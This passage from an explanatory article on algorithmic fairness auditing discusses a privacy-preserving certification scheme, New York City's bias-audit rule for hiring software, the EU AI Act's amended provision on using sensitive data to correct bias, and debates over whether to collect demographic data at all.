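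Kilbertus and colleagues use this to do three things:

- **Certify a model.** The company and the regulator check whether the model meets a fairness condition. The one in the paper is that the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's must be at least *p*%. This is the impact ratio for two groups, so the hiring model, at 0.70, would fail if *p* were 80.
- **Train a fair model.** The company trains its model under a limit on how closely scores may follow group membership.
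- **Check a decision.** A company might certify one model and then use another. The regulator therefore keeps a digital fingerprint of the certified model. If an applicant challenges a rejection, the regulator can check whether that model would have rejected her too.

The limit used in training is

|average of (*z* − *z̄*) × *s*| ≤ *c*

where *z* is an applicant's group, coded 0 or 1, *z̄* is the average of *z*, *s* is the model's score before it becomes a decision, and *c* is the largest value allowed. If one group tends to score higher, the average moves away from zero. The vertical bars discard the sign, so the method works equally well with "Gender 1" and "Gender 2".

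Kilbertus and colleagues tested the system on five real datasets, using a laptop. Certification took less than a second, and training took from one minute for 512 records to 111 minutes for 65,536. Accuracy stayed within 4% of an ordinary method that can read the group data. The system performed worst on criminal justice records with seven sensitive attributes, one of which had only 10 positive cases in the training data. As the limit tightened, the model tended to give everyone a negative prediction.

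Of these designs, this one protects privacy best, but it fails if the company and the regulator secretly combine their numbers. The company also still sees applicants' other details and may be able to guess gender from them. Hiding those details too would only double the computation, but the developers could no longer explore their data.

The design removes some of the decisions where a group's name could influence judgement. Developers receive only a pass or a fail, so they can't explain away a gap between groups, but they can't investigate it either. Somebody who knows what the groups are still has to choose them, the fairness condition and the value of *p*.

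### New York City requires the names

Local Law 144 prohibits employers in New York City from using software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions in hiring or promotion unless the software has had a bias audit in the past year. The city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The detailed rules, which took effect on July 5, 2023, are in the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

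The rule requires an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, using the categories on a federal employment form. Employers must publish these ratios on their websites, along with the number of applicants and the selection rate in each category. A summary that listed "Sex 1" and "Race 3" would not comply. The rule does not set a minimum ratio for the software.

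The rule does, however, suit a separate key holder. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the software, or who has a financial interest in a company that did. The rule doesn't require developers to see group names while they work, so they could use codes until the audit is published.

Once the summary is published, the codes are probably useless for the same data. The rule includes an invented example with 1,390 male and 1,181 female applicants. A developer whose own table shows 1,181 people in "Gender 1" could tell from the published summary that this group is female. She could also identify every racial group, because they all differ in size. She should therefore record her decisions before publication, because new codes won't hide groups that she can recognise by their size.

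The example also shows why the rule requires ratios for combinations of sex and race. Women have an impact ratio of 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. But Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, the lowest in any of the three tables. There are only 17 of them, and the rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must explain the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

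The audit can't categorize applicants who don't give their sex or race, but it has to state how many there were. In the example there are 250, about 9% of everyone the software assessed.

### The EU restricts the data

EU law instead limits who may use sensitive data to look for bias. Its general privacy law, the GDPR, gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A column of women and men would therefore normally fall outside this limit, but a column of ethnic groups would fall under it, even with coded names, if the company could decode them.

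The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, use special categories of personal data to correct bias. Lawmakers changed this in 2026 with a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on July 27, 2026, replaces the old provision, Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a.

Article 4a extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use them. The European Union gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits, which could keep some groups from using public services even if it isn't classed as high-risk. The European Commission had wanted to relax the legal test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force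 today* (2026). The omnibus postponed many duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so that companies can look for bias while they prepare for those duties.

A company that relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
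2. The company limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
4. No other parties receive the data or gain access to them.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

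A record reading "Applicant 4817, Roma" could satisfy the pseudonymisation part of the second condition if the company stored the applicant's name elsewhere. The law does not require companies to hide the word "Roma" from developers, though a company could do so as an extra precaution.

The fourth condition could cause problems for a key holder or auditor outside the company. An outside partner that recorded people's perceived ethnicity, as Airbnb's partner does in the United States, would seem to have the access that the condition forbids. A contractor working under the company's instructions may not count as another party, but companies would need legal advice on that. It is probably safer to have an internal key holder who gives outsiders only totals. Deleting individual records makes it harder to compare audits over several years, so the company should keep those totals, with the groups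 named.

The rules may change again. Separate proposals to amend the GDPR itself were still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Whether to collect the data at all

Each of these arrangements assumes that somebody should record people's demographic groups. Andrus and Villeneuve, writing at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, argue that recording them can harm the people it is meant to help.

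Some of the harm is to individuals, whose demographic data can be used to discriminate against them or, at worst, to detain and deport them. Leaving immigration status out of the dataset may not help, because others can infer it from country of birth and language. A company may also put people in the wrong category or use their data for purposes they never agreed to.

Other harms affect whole communities. Collecting data in the name of fairness can expand surveillance of groups that already face too much of it. It can also entrench a crude definition of group membership and let companies decide what counts as unfair treatment.

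A separate key holder reduces the danger of leaks and misuse but does little about other problems. Airbnb's design, for example, guards carefully against exposing anyone's perceived race, but a stranger chooses the label from a photo. Andrus and Villeneuve object that this way of collecting data lets a company define people without giving them a say. Basu and colleagues reasonably answer that hosts discriminate based on the race they perceive, so an audit of hosts should measure perceived race. That argument wouldn't justify guessing people's race for every other purpose.

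The main argument for collecting demographic data is that nobody can correct a disparity they can't see. Andrus and Villeneuve accept much of this. They describe a cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals expose egregious discrimination, and the company hurriedly redesigns the system, while subtler discrimination probably stays hidden. They also point out that many American states and localities left race out of their early COVID-19 records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

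A Black guest whose Airbnb request fails can't tell whether a white guest would have got the booking. An analyst would need about 1,450 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between Black and white guests in Airbnb's 2021 figures, far more than any one guest will make.

This argument is convincing only if the company acts on what it finds. Otherwise people bear the risks of having their data collected and get nothing in return. Some companies may even prefer not to know, since discovering discrimination without a plan to fix it can expose them to lawsuits, as Andrus and Villeneuve note. They don't oppose all collection, but they want these questions settled before it begins. Bogen similarly advises companies to design the collection with the communities it affects.

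She also suggests ways to look for bias without collecting new data about real people. A company can test a résumé scanner with invented applicants, much as researchers have tested language models, or compare how a system treats postcodes with different populations. These methods can miss problems that only real applicants' data would reveal. But because invented applicants have no privacy to protect, the company can test named groups without a key holder.
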